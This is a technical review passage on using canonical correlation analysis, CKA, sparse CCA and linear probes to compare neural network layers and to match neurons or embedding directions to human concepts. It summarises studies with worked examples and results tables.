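The first step removes directions along which the activations hardly vary, which Raghu and colleagues found to be mostly noise. Suppose two layers of 200 neurons each share 50 directions exactly, and the other 150 directions in each layer contain only faint, unrelated noise. The average correlation is about 0.25 over all 200 directions, but rises to 1 once the first step removes the noise.

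Raghu and colleagues used the score to follow networks through training on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. They compared every layer at many points in training with every layer of the finished network. Layers nearer the input generally settled earlier. This suggested that training could use less computation if layers stopped updating one by one, starting with those nearest the input.

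The definition of a neuron in these studies depends on the type of layer. A convolutional layer consists of channels, and each channel applies one detector at every position in the picture. To compare two versions of the same layer, Raghu and colleagues treated each channel as one variable and each position in each picture as a separate row. To compare different layers, whose positions do not correspond, they treated each position in each channel as a separate variable.

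Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, found that it is a mistake to weight every canonical correlation equally, as a plain average does. When they compared layers during training with their final versions, many correlations were still changing long after the network's performance had levelled off. The directions that stabilised early remained stable while the rest kept drifting, so the drifting ones were probably noise that the network's performance did not depend on.

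Their remedy, projection-weighted CCA, gives more weight to variates that account for more of the layer's activity. If h_i is the i-th variate of the first layer and z_j holds the activations of neuron j, the weight of the i-th correlation is proportional to

α_i = Σ_j |h_i'z_j|.

After rescaling, the weights add up to 1, and the similarity is the weighted sum of the canonical correlations. For example, correlations of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2 have a plain average of 0.55. If the first two variates each have a weight of 0.45 and the other two each have 0.05, the weighted average is 0.83. The result can depend on which layer supplies the weights.

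With this measure, Morcos and colleagues compared networks that generalise with networks that memorise. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with correct labels and five with randomly shuffled labels. In early layers, the networks were about equally similar within each group. In later layers, the generalising networks were much more similar to each other than the memorising networks were. The memorising networks were no more similar to each other than to the generalising ones, even though all five had learned the same shuffled labels. The plain average showed the same broad pattern but not the increase in similarity among generalising networks in the last two layers.

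### Why mixing the neurons changes nothing

These comparisons work without matching neurons because of the property Hotelling wanted, that canonical correlations do not change under any invertible linear mixing of a layer's neurons. The proof is short. Let A be an invertible p × p matrix, and replace the activation matrix X with XA, so that each new column is a weighted sum of the old neurons. For any weights u on the old neurons, the weights A⁻¹u on the new columns give

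(XA)(A⁻¹u) = Xu.

Every variate available before the mixing is therefore still available. The mixing also adds no new ones, because any weights w on the new columns give (XA)w = X(Aw), which was already available from the old neurons. The highest correlation with the other table is thus the same. Later pairs must be uncorrelated with earlier ones, but this condition also depends only on the variates, so the later correlations stay the same too. Only the weights change, from u to A⁻¹u.

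In the earlier example with six pictures, subtracting three quarters of neuron 2 from neuron 1 gave a correlation of 0.94 with the dog label. Suppose we replace the two neurons with their sum and difference. A weight of 0.125 on the sum and 0.875 on the difference gives the same variate and correlation, although neither column is a neuron any longer.

This property allows CCA to compare networks whose neurons differ in order, scale and number, but it also hides what each neuron does. For example, neuron 1 in layer A might follow a dog signal and neuron 2 a grass signal, where the two signals are uncorrelated and have unit variance. If the neurons in layer B are (dog + grass)/√2 and (grass − dog)/√2, both canonical correlations between the layers are 1, even though only layer A has a dog neuron.

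### The objection to this invariance

In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argued that CCA disregards how much each direction varies, and that it gives perfect correlations when neurons outnumber samples. They pointed out that networks with different starting weights develop similar high-variance directions, and that how fast a network learns along a direction depends on that direction's variance. A measure that ignores variance gives the same score to two layers that agree only on their highest-variance directions as to two that agree only on their lowest-variance ones.

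Their alternative is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Its linear version, for centred activations, is

CKA = ‖X₂'X₁‖² / (‖X₁'X₁‖ · ‖X₂'X₂‖),

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. CKA is high when pairs of inputs that produce similar activations in one layer also do so in the other. Kornblith and colleagues show that it also resembles CCA with each direction weighted by its variance.

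Suppose each layer has two uncorrelated directions with variances 9 and 1. The mean canonical correlation is 0.5 whether the layers share only the strong direction or only the weak one, but CKA is 81/82 (about 0.99) in the first case and 1/82 (about 0.01) in the second.

Kornblith and colleagues trained ten networks with the same ten-layer design on CIFAR-10, each from different starting weights. They then used each measure to find, for every layer of one network, the most similar layer in another, which should be the layer at the same depth. Linear CKA picked the right layer 99.3% of the time. Most of the CCA measures were close to chance, which is roughly 10% with about ten layers to choose from: the mean canonical correlation was right 1.4% of the time, the mean squared canonical correlation 10.6%, the two versions of SVCCA 9.9% and 15.1%, and projection-weighted CCA 11.1%.

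This is strong evidence against using CCA to match layers in these convolutional networks. But when Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, all the measures did clearly better than chance, and the mean squared canonical correlation was among the best.

### Which changes should a measure ignore?

The case for CCA's invariance to invertible linear transformations is that a network's next layer can undo them. If that layer multiplies the activations X by a weight matrix W, replacing X with XA and W with A⁻¹W leaves the product, and so the network's output, unchanged. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) concludes that activations are defined only up to such transformations. In its experiments, inserting such transformations into trained networks greatly changed which inputs appeared similar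 but did not change the predictions. It recommends using either quantities that do not depend on the transformation or coordinates that the analyst has explicitly chosen.

On the other side, *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) uses the example of batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's activations. This is an invertible linear transformation, but adding it changes how a network behaves, so it is not clear that a similarity measure should be unaffected by it. SVCCA is almost completely unaffected. Raghu and colleagues found that it gave nearly perfect similarity between batch normalisation layers and the layers before them.

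Both arguments are sound, but only the first compensates for the change in the next layer's weights. Someone asking what information the next layer could read from the activations may want CCA's invariance, while someone studying how training shaped the network may want variance to affect the comparison. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) similarly treats the choice as an assumption about which transformations preserve meaningful content. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) says that dependence on the coordinates can be "either a bug or a feature", depending on the scientific goal.

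*A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) points out that nobody has an independent standard for a good similarity score, so better data may not settle the disagreement. The layer-matching test comes close to such a standard, but only for networks with the same design. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) cite evidence that network width and depth bias both CKA and SVCCA. They also find that removing superposition before comparing networks often makes them look more alike. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) calibrates the scores against a null baseline to control for width and depth.

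CKA is no better than CCA for matching neurons to concepts. Rotating the activations does not change CKA, yet a rotation alone turns layer A, which has a dog neuron, into layer B, which has none. The analyst needs a method that is sensitive to rotations.

### What the l1 penalty changes

An l1 penalty depends on the neuron basis because it adds up the absolute weights of individual neurons. In layer A, the weights (1, 0) reproduce the dog signal exactly, and their l1 norm is 1. In layer B, reproducing the signal takes weights of about (0.71, −0.71), whose l1 norm is 1.41, so the penalty on the same variate is 41% larger. If the penalty is strong enough to leave only one neuron, the correlation with the dog signal remains 1 in layer A and falls to 0.71 in layer B.

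The effect grows with the size of the layer. A rotation can spread a single weight evenly over 1,000 neurons, which makes the penalty on the same variate almost 32 times as large.

Reordering the neurons or flipping their signs does not change the l1 norm. Rescaling individual neurons makes no difference either, if the analyst first scales every column to unit variance. These changes keep each neuron separate, so sparse CCA ignores only differences that do not affect which neuron does what.

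| Measure | Reordering the neurons | Rotation | Any invertible mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean canonical correlation | Same | Same | Same |
| SVCCA | Same | Same | Same only if the first step keeps the same directions |
| Projection-weighted CCA | Same | Can change | Can change |
| Linear CKA | Same | Same | Can change |
| Sparse CCA with an l1 penalty | Same | Can change | Can change |

Projection-weighted CCA depends on the neuron basis because its formula for α_i also sums absolute values over neurons. But these sums are only weights for averaging the correlations, so the method doesn't produce a list of neurons.

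*Sparse canonical correlation analysis from a predictive point of view* mentions that a suitable rotation of a sparse solution can make the variates of different pairs orthogonal, but the solution is then no longer sparse.

### When the neuron basis means something

A method tied to the neuron basis is useful only if that basis reflects how the network works, which varies from one part of a network to another. In many language models, a vector called the residual stream passes from layer to layer, and each layer adds to it. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, describes how to rotate such hidden coordinates and adjust the neighbouring weights so that the output stays exactly the same. Some models allow any rotation, while others allow only rotations that preserve the mean.

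Karasan tested a procedure that estimates how many components a set of activations has by shuffling each coordinate separately. In a control experiment, rotating the activations changed the estimate in 1,141 of 1,200 cases, even though the rotations left the variances of the principal components exactly unchanged. Karasan did not test sparse CCA, but its l1 penalty also depends on the choice of coordinates. A list of residual stream coordinates matched to a concept could therefore change completely under a rotation that has no effect on the model's output.

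When a network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, the neuron axes have a special role in the network's computation. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Applying the ReLU and then rotating the activations generally gives a different result from rotating them first.

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) uses this fact to prove that matching layers can imply matching neurons. It calls two networks weakly aligned at a layer if a linear map plus a constant turns one network's activations into the other's, and strongly aligned if individual neurons match up to reordering and rescaling. The theorem assumes weak alignment at two adjacent layers. A ReLU neuron creates a kink in the next layer's activations at the inputs where the neuron's value crosses zero. An invertible linear map cannot remove the kink, so the other network must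 have a neuron that crosses zero at the same inputs, and that neuron must be a multiple of the first.

The proof covers only neurons that the task uses. If solving the task requires at least m such neurons in a layer of d neurons, at least a fraction m/d of the layer's neurons must match. The exact version also requires perfect weak alignment, which real networks almost never have, but Yamins and Nayebi also prove approximate versions. Even a perfect match between networks would not show that the neurons correspond to human concepts, because two networks could share the same neurons while each of those neurons responded to both dogs and grass.

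### Predicting units from a few units in another network

Two years before SVCCA, Li and colleagues tested how far individual neurons match across networks. They trained four networks on the large picture collection ImageNet, all with the same design based on the image classifier AlexNet. The networks differed only in their random starting weights, and each classified between 58.6% and 58.9% of the validation pictures correctly. For convolutional layers, Li and colleagues treated each channel as one unit.

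The first step was to find each unit's most correlated partner in a second network. Some units had nearly perfect partners, but others had none with a correlation above 0.5. The share without such a partner rose from 17% in the first convolutional layer to 92% in the fourth.

They then used a "mapping layer" to predict each unit in one network from a weighted sum of the units at the same depth in the other. The layer was a set of lasso regressions, one for each target unit. Each regression resembles one half of Wilms and Croux's alternating scheme, with the other side fixed on a single variable. Only the predicting side was sparse, and the method did not look for combinations of target units.

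| Convolutional layer | Units | Share without a partner above 0.5 | Error without penalty | Error with penalty 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% | 0.170 | 0.172 |
| 2 | 256 | 37% | 0.372 | 0.392 |
| 3 | 384 | 63% | 0.434 | 0.462 |
| 4 | 384 | 92% | 0.478 | 0.477 |
| 5 | 256 | 75% | 0.484 | 0.436 |

In the first two layers, a penalty of 0.001 set most weights to zero but hardly raised the error. In the second layer, the mapping used an average of 2.5 units to predict each target. For the first layer, Li and colleagues preferred a penalty of about 0.0025, which left an average of 4.7 units per target and gave an error of 0.235.

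A sparse prediction can be nearly as good as a dense one and still be poor. With the heaviest penalty, 0.1, the error was about 0.5 in every layer, which is probably close to the error from predicting nothing. Relative to that baseline, the 4.7 units in the first layer removed about half of the error, while the 2.5 units in the second removed less than a quarter. Using all 256 units in the second layer did only slightly better.

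In the third to fifth layers, predictions were poor even without a penalty, and Li and colleagues drew no firm conclusions about these layers. The networks may have learned different features there, or the mapping may not have trained well. A mild penalty of 0.0001 lowered the error in every layer, from 0.478 to 0.423 in the fourth, which is some evidence for the second explanation. If the unpenalised mapping had already found the best weights, the penalty should not have helped this much, unless that mapping was overfitting.

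Li and colleagues concluded that the first two layers mix two kinds of code. The code is local, with one unit carrying the feature, where a unit has a single close partner. It is slightly distributed where a unit has no close partner but a few units together predict it. A fully distributed code would have required most of the units for each prediction. They also found that small groups of units in different networks covered similar subspaces but divided them differently. A list of neurons from one network may therefore have no exact counterpart in another, even if both networks carry the same information.

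Raghu and colleagues reached a compatible result with dense CCA. In a layer of 512 neurons, the first 25 SVCCA directions were enough for nearly full accuracy. But when they kept only the 100 neurons most important to these directions, accuracy was lower than with the first 20 directions alone. They inferred that each direction was spread over at least five neurons on average. Part of this spread may come from CCA itself, which easily blends directions with similar correlations.

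### Sparse CCA between health models

*Emergent Symbolic Structure in Health Foundation Models* (Katuwal, Koparkar and colleagues, 2026) applied sparse CCA to pairs of neural networks. The researchers, at Apple, used three models trained on about 20 million minutes of wearable-device data from some 172,000 people. Two models used an optical pulse signal and one used movement. Each model turned a minute of data into an embedding of 256 numbers, and the researchers averaged each person's embeddings into one row.

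They did not apply CCA directly to the neurons of the models. They first broke each model's embeddings down into 256 components, using one of three methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds uncorrelated directions of high variance, independent component analysis (ICA) looks for statistically independent sources, and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) builds the data from parts that only add up. With S₁ and S₂ as the covariance tables of the two models' components and S₁₂ as the covariances between them, sparse CCA then chose the weight matrices W₁ and W₂ that

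maximise tr(W₁'S₁₂W₂) − λ(‖W₁‖₁ + ‖W₂‖₁), subject to W₁'S₁W₁ = I and W₂'S₂W₂ = I.

The trace, tr, sums the covariances of all the pairs of variates, and the l1 penalty applies to both sides. This method selects principal components, each of which can depend on all 256 embedding dimensions, so a direction that uses only three components could still involve every dimension.

The analysis used 30,000 people whose data were not used to train the models. Katuwal and colleagues fitted the components, the CCA weights and all classifiers on 80% of them and evaluated them on the remaining 20%, about 6,000 people. Dense CCA gave correlations of about 0.99 for the strongest pairs between one of the pulse models and the movement model, whichever method produced the components. Sparse CCA kept more than 95% of the dense alignment with penalties up to 0.02, but alignment fell substantially above 0.04.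 Much of what the two models share therefore depends on fairly few components per direction.

Katuwal and colleagues had 23 yes-or-no labels for the participants, covering health conditions, sex, age, body mass index and blood type, but did not use them as one of the two tables in the CCA. They used the labels afterwards to interpret individual components, by comparing each component's values between people with and without a label. These were mainly ICA components paired one to one, not the sparse CCA directions.

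They did use the labels to test the sparse CCA directions as a group. They trained a classifier to predict a label from one model's variates and then applied it to the other model's variates. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random person with the label above a random person without it, so 0.5 is guessing. These are the results for predicting sex, averaged over all ordered pairs of models:

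| Components | λ = 0.08 | λ = 0.02 | λ = 0.0001 | Dense CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| PCA | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| NMF | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.66 |

With dense CCA, ICA and PCA gave almost the same result, as expected when one set of components is an invertible mixture of the other. With the heaviest penalty, they were 0.30 apart, so the penalty's effect on the same embeddings depended strongly on the coordinates. Some of the gap must have another cause, however, because PCA improved from 0.83 to 1.00 with a penalty of only 0.0001, which should barely change the solution. The sparse and dense versions probably also differed in some other way, such as how they scaled the variates.

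Blood type served as a negative control, since it has no known effect on pulse or movement signals. If the alignment had created false signals, classifiers might have appeared to predict blood type across models. Their AUC for blood type was at most about 0.58, compared with 0.71 to 0.83 for health conditions under the best alignments. The share of AUC kept after transfer can be misleading when the original AUC is low. For blood type A+, the best PCA result kept 98% of an original AUC of only 0.56.

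The health conditions were also easier to predict from the aligned variates than from age, sex and body mass index alone, so the models appear to share more than basic demographic information. But all three models were trained on data from the same 172,000 people, which Katuwal and colleagues acknowledge may account for some of the alignment. The blood-type control cannot rule this out, and it does not test whether sparse CCA selected the right components.

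## Matching activations to human labels

An analyst can use CCA to relate activations to human labels by replacing the second activation matrix with a concept matrix Y. Few researchers have done this, and most used dense CCA on word vectors or whole layers. The closest sparse example matches sentence embeddings with words, not neurons with concepts. In each case, how the researchers encoded the labels as numbers affected which matches CCA could find.

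### Building the concept matrix

The simplest concept matrix contains binary tags, 1 where a tag applies and 0 where it does not. A tag's frequency limits its correlation with a given neuron. Suppose 10% of the pictures show dogs, 30% show animals, including the dogs, and a neuron outputs 1 for every dog and 0 for everything else. The neuron correlates perfectly with the dog tag but only at 0.51 with the animal tag, even though it fires only on pictures of animals. If a tag is rare, a handful of pictures can determine which neurons match it, because after scaling to unit variance, a tag that applies to 1% of the pictures has a value of about 10 on those pictures and −0.1 on the rest.

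One-hot coding gives each class its own column, and each input has a 1 in exactly one of them. With these labels, dense CCA finds the same directions as linear discriminant analysis, a classical method for separating known groups. Because the columns always add up to 1, q classes allow at most q − 1 pairs of variates, and the concept weights become ambiguous. For the classes dog, cat and car, the weights (1, 1, 0) give dogs and cats a value of 1 and cars a value of 0. The weights (0, 0, −1) give 0 and −1, which is the same variate after centring. An l1 penalty is smaller for the second version, whose absolute weights add up to 1 instead of 2, so the output would be "not a car", even though a person might call the same concept "pet". If the analyst dropped the car column to make Σ_Y invertible, only the "dog or cat" version would be possible.

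Graded values, such as ratings or proportions, record how strongly a label applies. CCA assumes that activation rises linearly with the rating. If ratings are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a neuron that switches on only above 0.9 has a correlation of 0.52 with them, even though the rating completely determines its output.

For text, the label columns can be word counts. These need no annotators and easily fill a thousand columns, but they record what the text contains rather than anyone's judgement of it. Words on the same topic also tend to occur together, so a method that ignores correlations among the labels is riskier with word counts than with 20 carefully chosen tags.

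### From single dimensions to whole embeddings

An early line of work matched word embeddings to linguistic properties. Each row of the two matrices is a word, and each dimension of the embedding takes the place of a neuron. Tsvetkov, Faruqui and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of Word Vector Representations by Subspace Alignment*, introduced a score called QVEC, which matches dimensions to properties one at a time:

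QVEC = max Σ_i Σ_j r(x_i, y_j) a_ij.

Here r(x_i, y_j) is the correlation between dimension i and property j, and a_ij is 1 if the two are matched and 0 otherwise. Each dimension can have at most one property, but a property can have any number of dimensions. The best matching therefore gives each dimension the property it correlates with most, and leaves out any dimension that has no positive correlation with any property. For the six pictures used earlier, this matches neurons 1 and 2 with dog and neuron 3 with grass, for a score of 0.80 + 0.55 + 0.96 = 2.31.

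Adding an exact copy of neuron 3 would raise this score to 3.27 without adding any information. *Correlation-based Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vector Representations* (Tsvetkov, Faruqui and Dyer, 2016) gives this as a reason why QVEC cannot compare embeddings of different sizes. It also objects that rotating an embedding changes the score, although the axes of word embeddings are generally arbitrary. The paper's replacement, QVEC-CCA, is the first canonical correlation between the embedding and the table of properties, which is 0.995 for the six pictures. QVEC-CCA does not change under rotation and cannot exceed 1, but it no longer matches individual dimensions with properties. It also uses only the first pair of variates, so an embedding that represents one combination of properties very well can score highly even if it represents the others badly.

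Tsvetkov and colleagues built two concept matrices from annotated text. The first covers 4,199 nouns and verbs and has 41 columns for broad senses, such as animal, food and motion. Each entry is the share of a word's occurrences that annotators marked with that sense, so "chicken" has 0.33 for animal and 0.67 for food. The second covers 10,865 words and has 45 columns for parts of speech.

They then trained 21 embedding models and checked whether the scores predicted how useful each model's vectors were in other language tasks. The table gives the correlation between score and task performance for 300-dimensional vectors.

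| Task | Labels in Y | QVEC | QVEC-CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting newsgroup posts | Senses | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Detecting metaphors | Senses | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Judging sentiment | Senses | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Tagging parts of speech | Parts of speech | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Parsing sentences | Parts of speech | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Tagging parts of speech | Both | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Parsing sentences | Both | 0.37 | 0.63 |

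The two scores predicted results on the three semantic tasks about equally well. QVEC-CCA predicted parsing results better, particularly with both sets of labels. Neither score was much use for part-of-speech tagging, since a correlation of 0.23 across 21 models could easily be chance. These results support using the scores to rank embeddings, but not as evidence that a particular dimension or direction represents a property. *Massively Multilingual Word Embeddings* (2016) used QVEC-CCA for the same purpose with multilingual embeddings.

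Some recent work still matches one unit at a time. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) does this with "modes", the units of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to represent activations using a few active units from a large set. It computes the correlation between every mode and every concept in the ImageNet hierarchy. To compare training settings, it adds up all the modes whose correlation with a class is above 0.2, or uses the mode with the highest correlation if none is. As with QVEC, this sum ignores overlap between the modes.

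### Whole layers against classes and words

In the paper that introduced SVCCA, Raghu and colleagues also used CCA to find where in a network information about a class appears. They chose five classes from an ImageNet classifier: fire truck, two similar breeds of terrier, husky and Eskimo dog. For each class, they computed the CCA similarity between every layer and the class's logit, its raw score before conversion to a probability. Convolutional layers can have too many neurons for ordinary CCA, so the researchers first applied a Fourier transform to each channel. If the dataset includes every shifted copy of each image, this splits the large covariance matrix into small blocks that can be processed separately.

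Similarity with the fire truck logit rose earlier in the network than similarity with the other logits, and the curves for the two breeds in each pair nearly coincided. Raghu and colleagues concluded that the method captures the meaning of the classes. But logits are the network's outputs, not human labels, so if the network mistakes a husky for an Eskimo dog, the logits contain the same mistake. The network computes its logits as weighted sums of its last hidden activations, so the correlation must reach 1 at that layer whatever the network has learned. The similar curves don't establish that the network represents the two breeds in a similar way. Each curve measures only how well a layer predicts one logit, so two classes could have identical curves while depending on entirely different neurons.

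Pasad, Chien and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Know About Words?*, compared layers with labels that do not come from the model itself. They studied ten models that learn from recordings by filling in masked stretches of speech, some of them with the help of pictures or video. Each row of the activation matrix was one spoken word, usually represented by a layer's average activations over the length of the word. They compared every layer with four tables, using projection-weighted CCA:

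- **Word identity:** 500 one-hot columns, for about 7,000 recordings of 500 words.
- **Pronunciation:** 128 columns taken from another trained network, so these are not labels a person could read.
- **Part of speech:** the 45 columns from the work on QVEC-CCA.
- **Meaning:** the 41 sense columns from the work on QVEC.

For the last three, they sampled 364,000 recordings of about 9,900 different words. They repeated each analysis on five splits of the data, and the results hardly changed.

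Pronunciation correlated most strongly with activations in lower layers, and part of speech and meaning with those in higher layers. The best layer also depended on the training task. Models that learn to recover low-level sound features correlated most with these properties in their middle layers (5 to 7 in the 12-layer models and 8 to 11 in the 24-layer one). Models that learn to predict units derived from an intermediate layer peaked in much later layers. Activations from the middle of a word correlated with its identity as strongly as the average over the whole word.

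The labels are assigned by word, so every recording of "light" gets the same row (0.52 noun, 0.41 adjective, 0.05 proper noun and 0.02 verb), however the speaker used it. The analysis cannot show whether a layer distinguishes the noun from the adjective. A layer that mainly identifies words could also correlate with the part-of-speech and sense labels, because the word determines both.

Information can also be hard to use even when the canonical correlation is high. The ten models had similar correlations with word identity. But when Pasad and colleagues tested whether two recordings contained the same word by measuring the angle between their averaged activations, the best and worst models had very different scores. Aligning the recordings moment by moment narrowed the gap, and training a small network on the activations narrowed it further. Pasad and colleagues suggest that some models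 spread information about a word over time in a way that averaging obscures. However, CCA used the same averages, so part of the gap probably arises because CCA can give more weight to the useful directions, whereas the angle depends mostly on the directions with the largest values.

### Sentence embeddings and words

Wu and colleagues applied sparse CCA to a language model's embeddings and a table of readable features. Their data was 20 Newsgroups, a set of posts from 20 online discussion groups. The activation matrix held an embedding of about 750 numbers for each post, from the Transformer all-mpnet-base-v2. The concept matrix had a column for each of up to 1,000 words. Its entries were TF-IDF values, which are higher when a word occurs often in a post and lower when it occurs in many other posts. Their method, ECCAR, can drop both embedding dimensions and words.

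They fitted either four or ten pairs of variates. The first four singular values of the covariance table stood out from the rest. When they applied an automatic rule for finding the bend in the curve to 100 random samples of 3,000 posts, it tended to choose nine or ten pairs.

The comparison of methods used the mean squared difference between the paired variates on posts not used for fitting. If both variates have unit variance and correlate at r, this error is 2 − 2r, so a correlation of 0.8 gives an error of 0.4. ECCAR and SAR, the method that alternates between lasso regressions, had similar errors, though SAR's were occasionally slightly lower and varied more, especially with few posts. ECCAR was 100 to almost 1,000 times faster.

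With 3,000 posts, 1,000 words and ten pairs of variates, ECCAR and SAR separated posts on different topics, while Witten's method mixed them. A plausible cause is that Witten's method assumes the variables are uncorrelated, but words on the same topic occur together.

Many of ECCAR's directions were easy to interpret from their largest word weights. The fourth separated posts about computer hardware, with words such as "disk" and "scsi" (a standard for connecting drives), from posts about operating systems and graphics, with words such as "windows", "graphics" and "version". The fifth separated discussions of guns and general policy from those of Middle East politics. Others were less clear, such as the first, which mixed computing with religion and politics.

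These contrasts largely follow the newsgroup labels, which ECCAR did not use. The collection has separate groups for PC hardware, Mac hardware, Microsoft Windows and graphics, and for guns and the Middle East. This agreement is good evidence that the directions describe real differences between posts. The correlation between embeddings and words is less surprising, since the model computes the embeddings from those words.

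The experiment does not yet match neurons to concepts, because the features were words and the activations were the model's final embeddings, not neurons inside it. Developers trained this model to place similar texts at a small angle to each other, and rotating all the embeddings together leaves those angles unchanged. There is therefore little reason to expect individual dimensions to be meaningful on their own. Wu and colleagues interpret only the word weights, which give a list of words for each direction in the embedding space. To get a list of neurons, an analyst would need activations from a layer where the neuron basis matters, such as a ReLU layer.

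### A few concepts for each image

As mentioned earlier, *SCoCCA* uses its l1 penalty to choose a few concepts for each image, not a few neurons for each concept. It works with CLIP, a model that gives pictures and captions embeddings in a shared space. X holds the embeddings of pictures and Y holds those of matching captions, such as "An image of a beagle". The method has three steps:

1. Run ordinary CCA on the two tables, and turn the picture weights U into concept vectors C = Σ_X U.
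2. Match each concept vector with one class by comparing it with the average embedding of that class's pictures. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard way to solve assignment problems, finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity.
3. For a new picture with centred embedding x, choose the concept coefficients w that minimise ½‖Cw − x‖² + λ‖w‖₁.

Multiplying U by Σ_X in the first step gives the covariance of each embedding dimension with each variate. The concept vectors are therefore closer to loadings than to weights, and they generally involve every dimension. Only the third step, a lasso, includes the penalty.

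The experiments used 500 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. One test set a concept's coefficient to zero, rebuilt the embedding and measured how far a classifier's probability for the matching class fell. Another test moved the coefficient from one concept to another and measured how much the probability of the new class rose. The table compares *SCoCCA* with three other methods. SpLiCE describes a picture as a mixture of a few words, TCAV learns a direction for each concept from labelled examples, and Varimax rotates principal components to make them easier to interpret.

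| Measure | *SCoCCA* | SpLiCE | TCAV | Varimax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in probability after removing a concept | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Rise in probability after moving a coefficient | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Similarity of rebuilt embedding to original | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Relative error of rebuilt embedding | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Sparsity of coefficients | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

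The rebuilt embeddings were very close to the originals. The paper gives the relative error as 0.04 in its results table and 0.02 in its text. CLIP classified pictures almost as accurately from the rebuilt embeddings (0.74) as from the originals (0.75). Removing a concept had a large effect, though the effect was slightly larger with TCAV.

The coefficients were not very sparse, however. The sparsity measure is 0 when all coefficients are equal and 1 when only one is non-zero, and *SCoCCA* scored 0.38, the same as Varimax. Accuracy was highest when about half of the coefficients were zero. With one concept for each of 500 classes, that leaves about 250 concepts per picture, far too many to read. These results suggest that dense CCA can find useful concept directions, but provide little evidence on whether a short list of concepts would be enough.

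### One concept at a time

If Y has only one column, CCA reduces to linear regression. Scale the label y to unit variance, so that its weight can only be 1 or −1. Choosing 1, the problem is to maximise u'Σ_Xy subject to u'Σ_X u = 1, where Σ_Xy holds each neuron's covariance with the label. The general solution from earlier becomes

u = Σ_X⁻¹Σ_Xy / ρ.

Apart from the division by ρ, these are the coefficients of an ordinary least-squares regression of the label on the neurons. The canonical correlation ρ is the square root of R², the share of the label's variance that the regression explains. For the dog label in the six pictures, ρ is 0.995 and R² is 0.99.

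Adding an l1 penalty gives a lasso if the algorithm uses the correlations among neurons. For ECCAR this is exact. With one label of unit variance, its objective expands to

½‖Xby'/n − I‖² + ρ‖b‖₁ = ‖y − Xb‖²/(2n) + ρ‖b‖₁ + constant,

where ρ is now the size of the penalty. The right-hand side is the standard lasso objective. Witten's method instead selects the neurons that individually correlate best with the concept, as described earlier. An analyst interested in a single concept therefore gains nothing from CCA that a sparse probe does not already provide. For yes-or-no labels, a logistic probe, which predicts the probability of the label, is usually a more natural choice than either.

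Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad (2022), in *Discovering Salient Neurons in deep NLP models*, used such probes to find neurons in three language models, BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa. For each word, they joined the activations of all 13 layers into one row of 9,984 neurons. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the word's tag by minimising

−Σ log P(tag | activations) + λ₁‖θ‖₁ + λ₂‖θ‖₂²,

where θ holds one weight for each combination of a neuron and a tag. The two penalties form an elastic net. Durrani and colleagues tried different values of λ₁ and λ₂, preferring those that separated the best and worst neurons clearly without costing much accuracy.

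To choose the final list of neurons, the method sorts them by absolute weight for each tag, rather than relying on the zeros in θ, and takes the top neurons that account for a small share of the total weight. It raises this share step by step to rank all the neurons. It then trains new probes on the top 1% of neurons, the top 2% and so on, until the accuracy is within one percentage point of the full probe's. This took 5% of the neurons for part-of-speech and semantic tags, and 10% for chunking, which divides sentences into phrases. The table shows the accuracy for BERT, in per cent, with a new probe trained on each set of neurons.

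| Neurons used | Part of speech | Semantic tags | Chunking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 9,984 | 96.16 | 92.11 | 95.09 |
| Highest-ranked 5% or 10% | 95.92 | 92.18 | 94.99 |
| Same number, chosen at random | 94.12 | 90.01 | 92.57 |
| Same number, lowest-ranked | 93.20 | 90.00 | 91.60 |
| Same number, ranked by Probeless | 95.45 | 90.87 | 90.36 |

Probes retrained on random neurons came within three percentage points of the accuracy of probes retrained on the highest-ranked neurons, on every task and in all three models. A probe trained on a short list of neurons can therefore be highly accurate even if those neurons are not special. The gap was much larger without retraining. When 20% of the neurons were kept and the rest set to zero, the original probe's accuracy on BERT's part-of-speech tags was 90% with the highest-ranked neurons and 28% with random ones. The original probe therefore relied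 on the highest-ranked neurons, but the results from retraining show that other neurons carried much of the same information.

Probeless ranks neurons by how much their activations differ between tags, without training a classifier. It did nearly as well as the elastic net on parts of speech, but on chunking in BERT it did worse than random selection. The neurons that score best individually may carry much of the same information, while a random set may cover more of what the layers contain. If so, Witten's method could have the same problem.

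Durrani and colleagues also checked whether the probes had just memorised words. They gave each word a random tag and compared a probe's accuracy on these tags with its accuracy on the real ones. For parts of speech in BERT, accuracy was 14 points higher on the real tags when the probe used all neurons, and 32 points higher when it used only the highest-ranked 5%. The larger gap suggests that the smaller probe relies less on memorisation, but it is weak evidence for the ranking, because any probe with so few inputs has less capacity to memorise.

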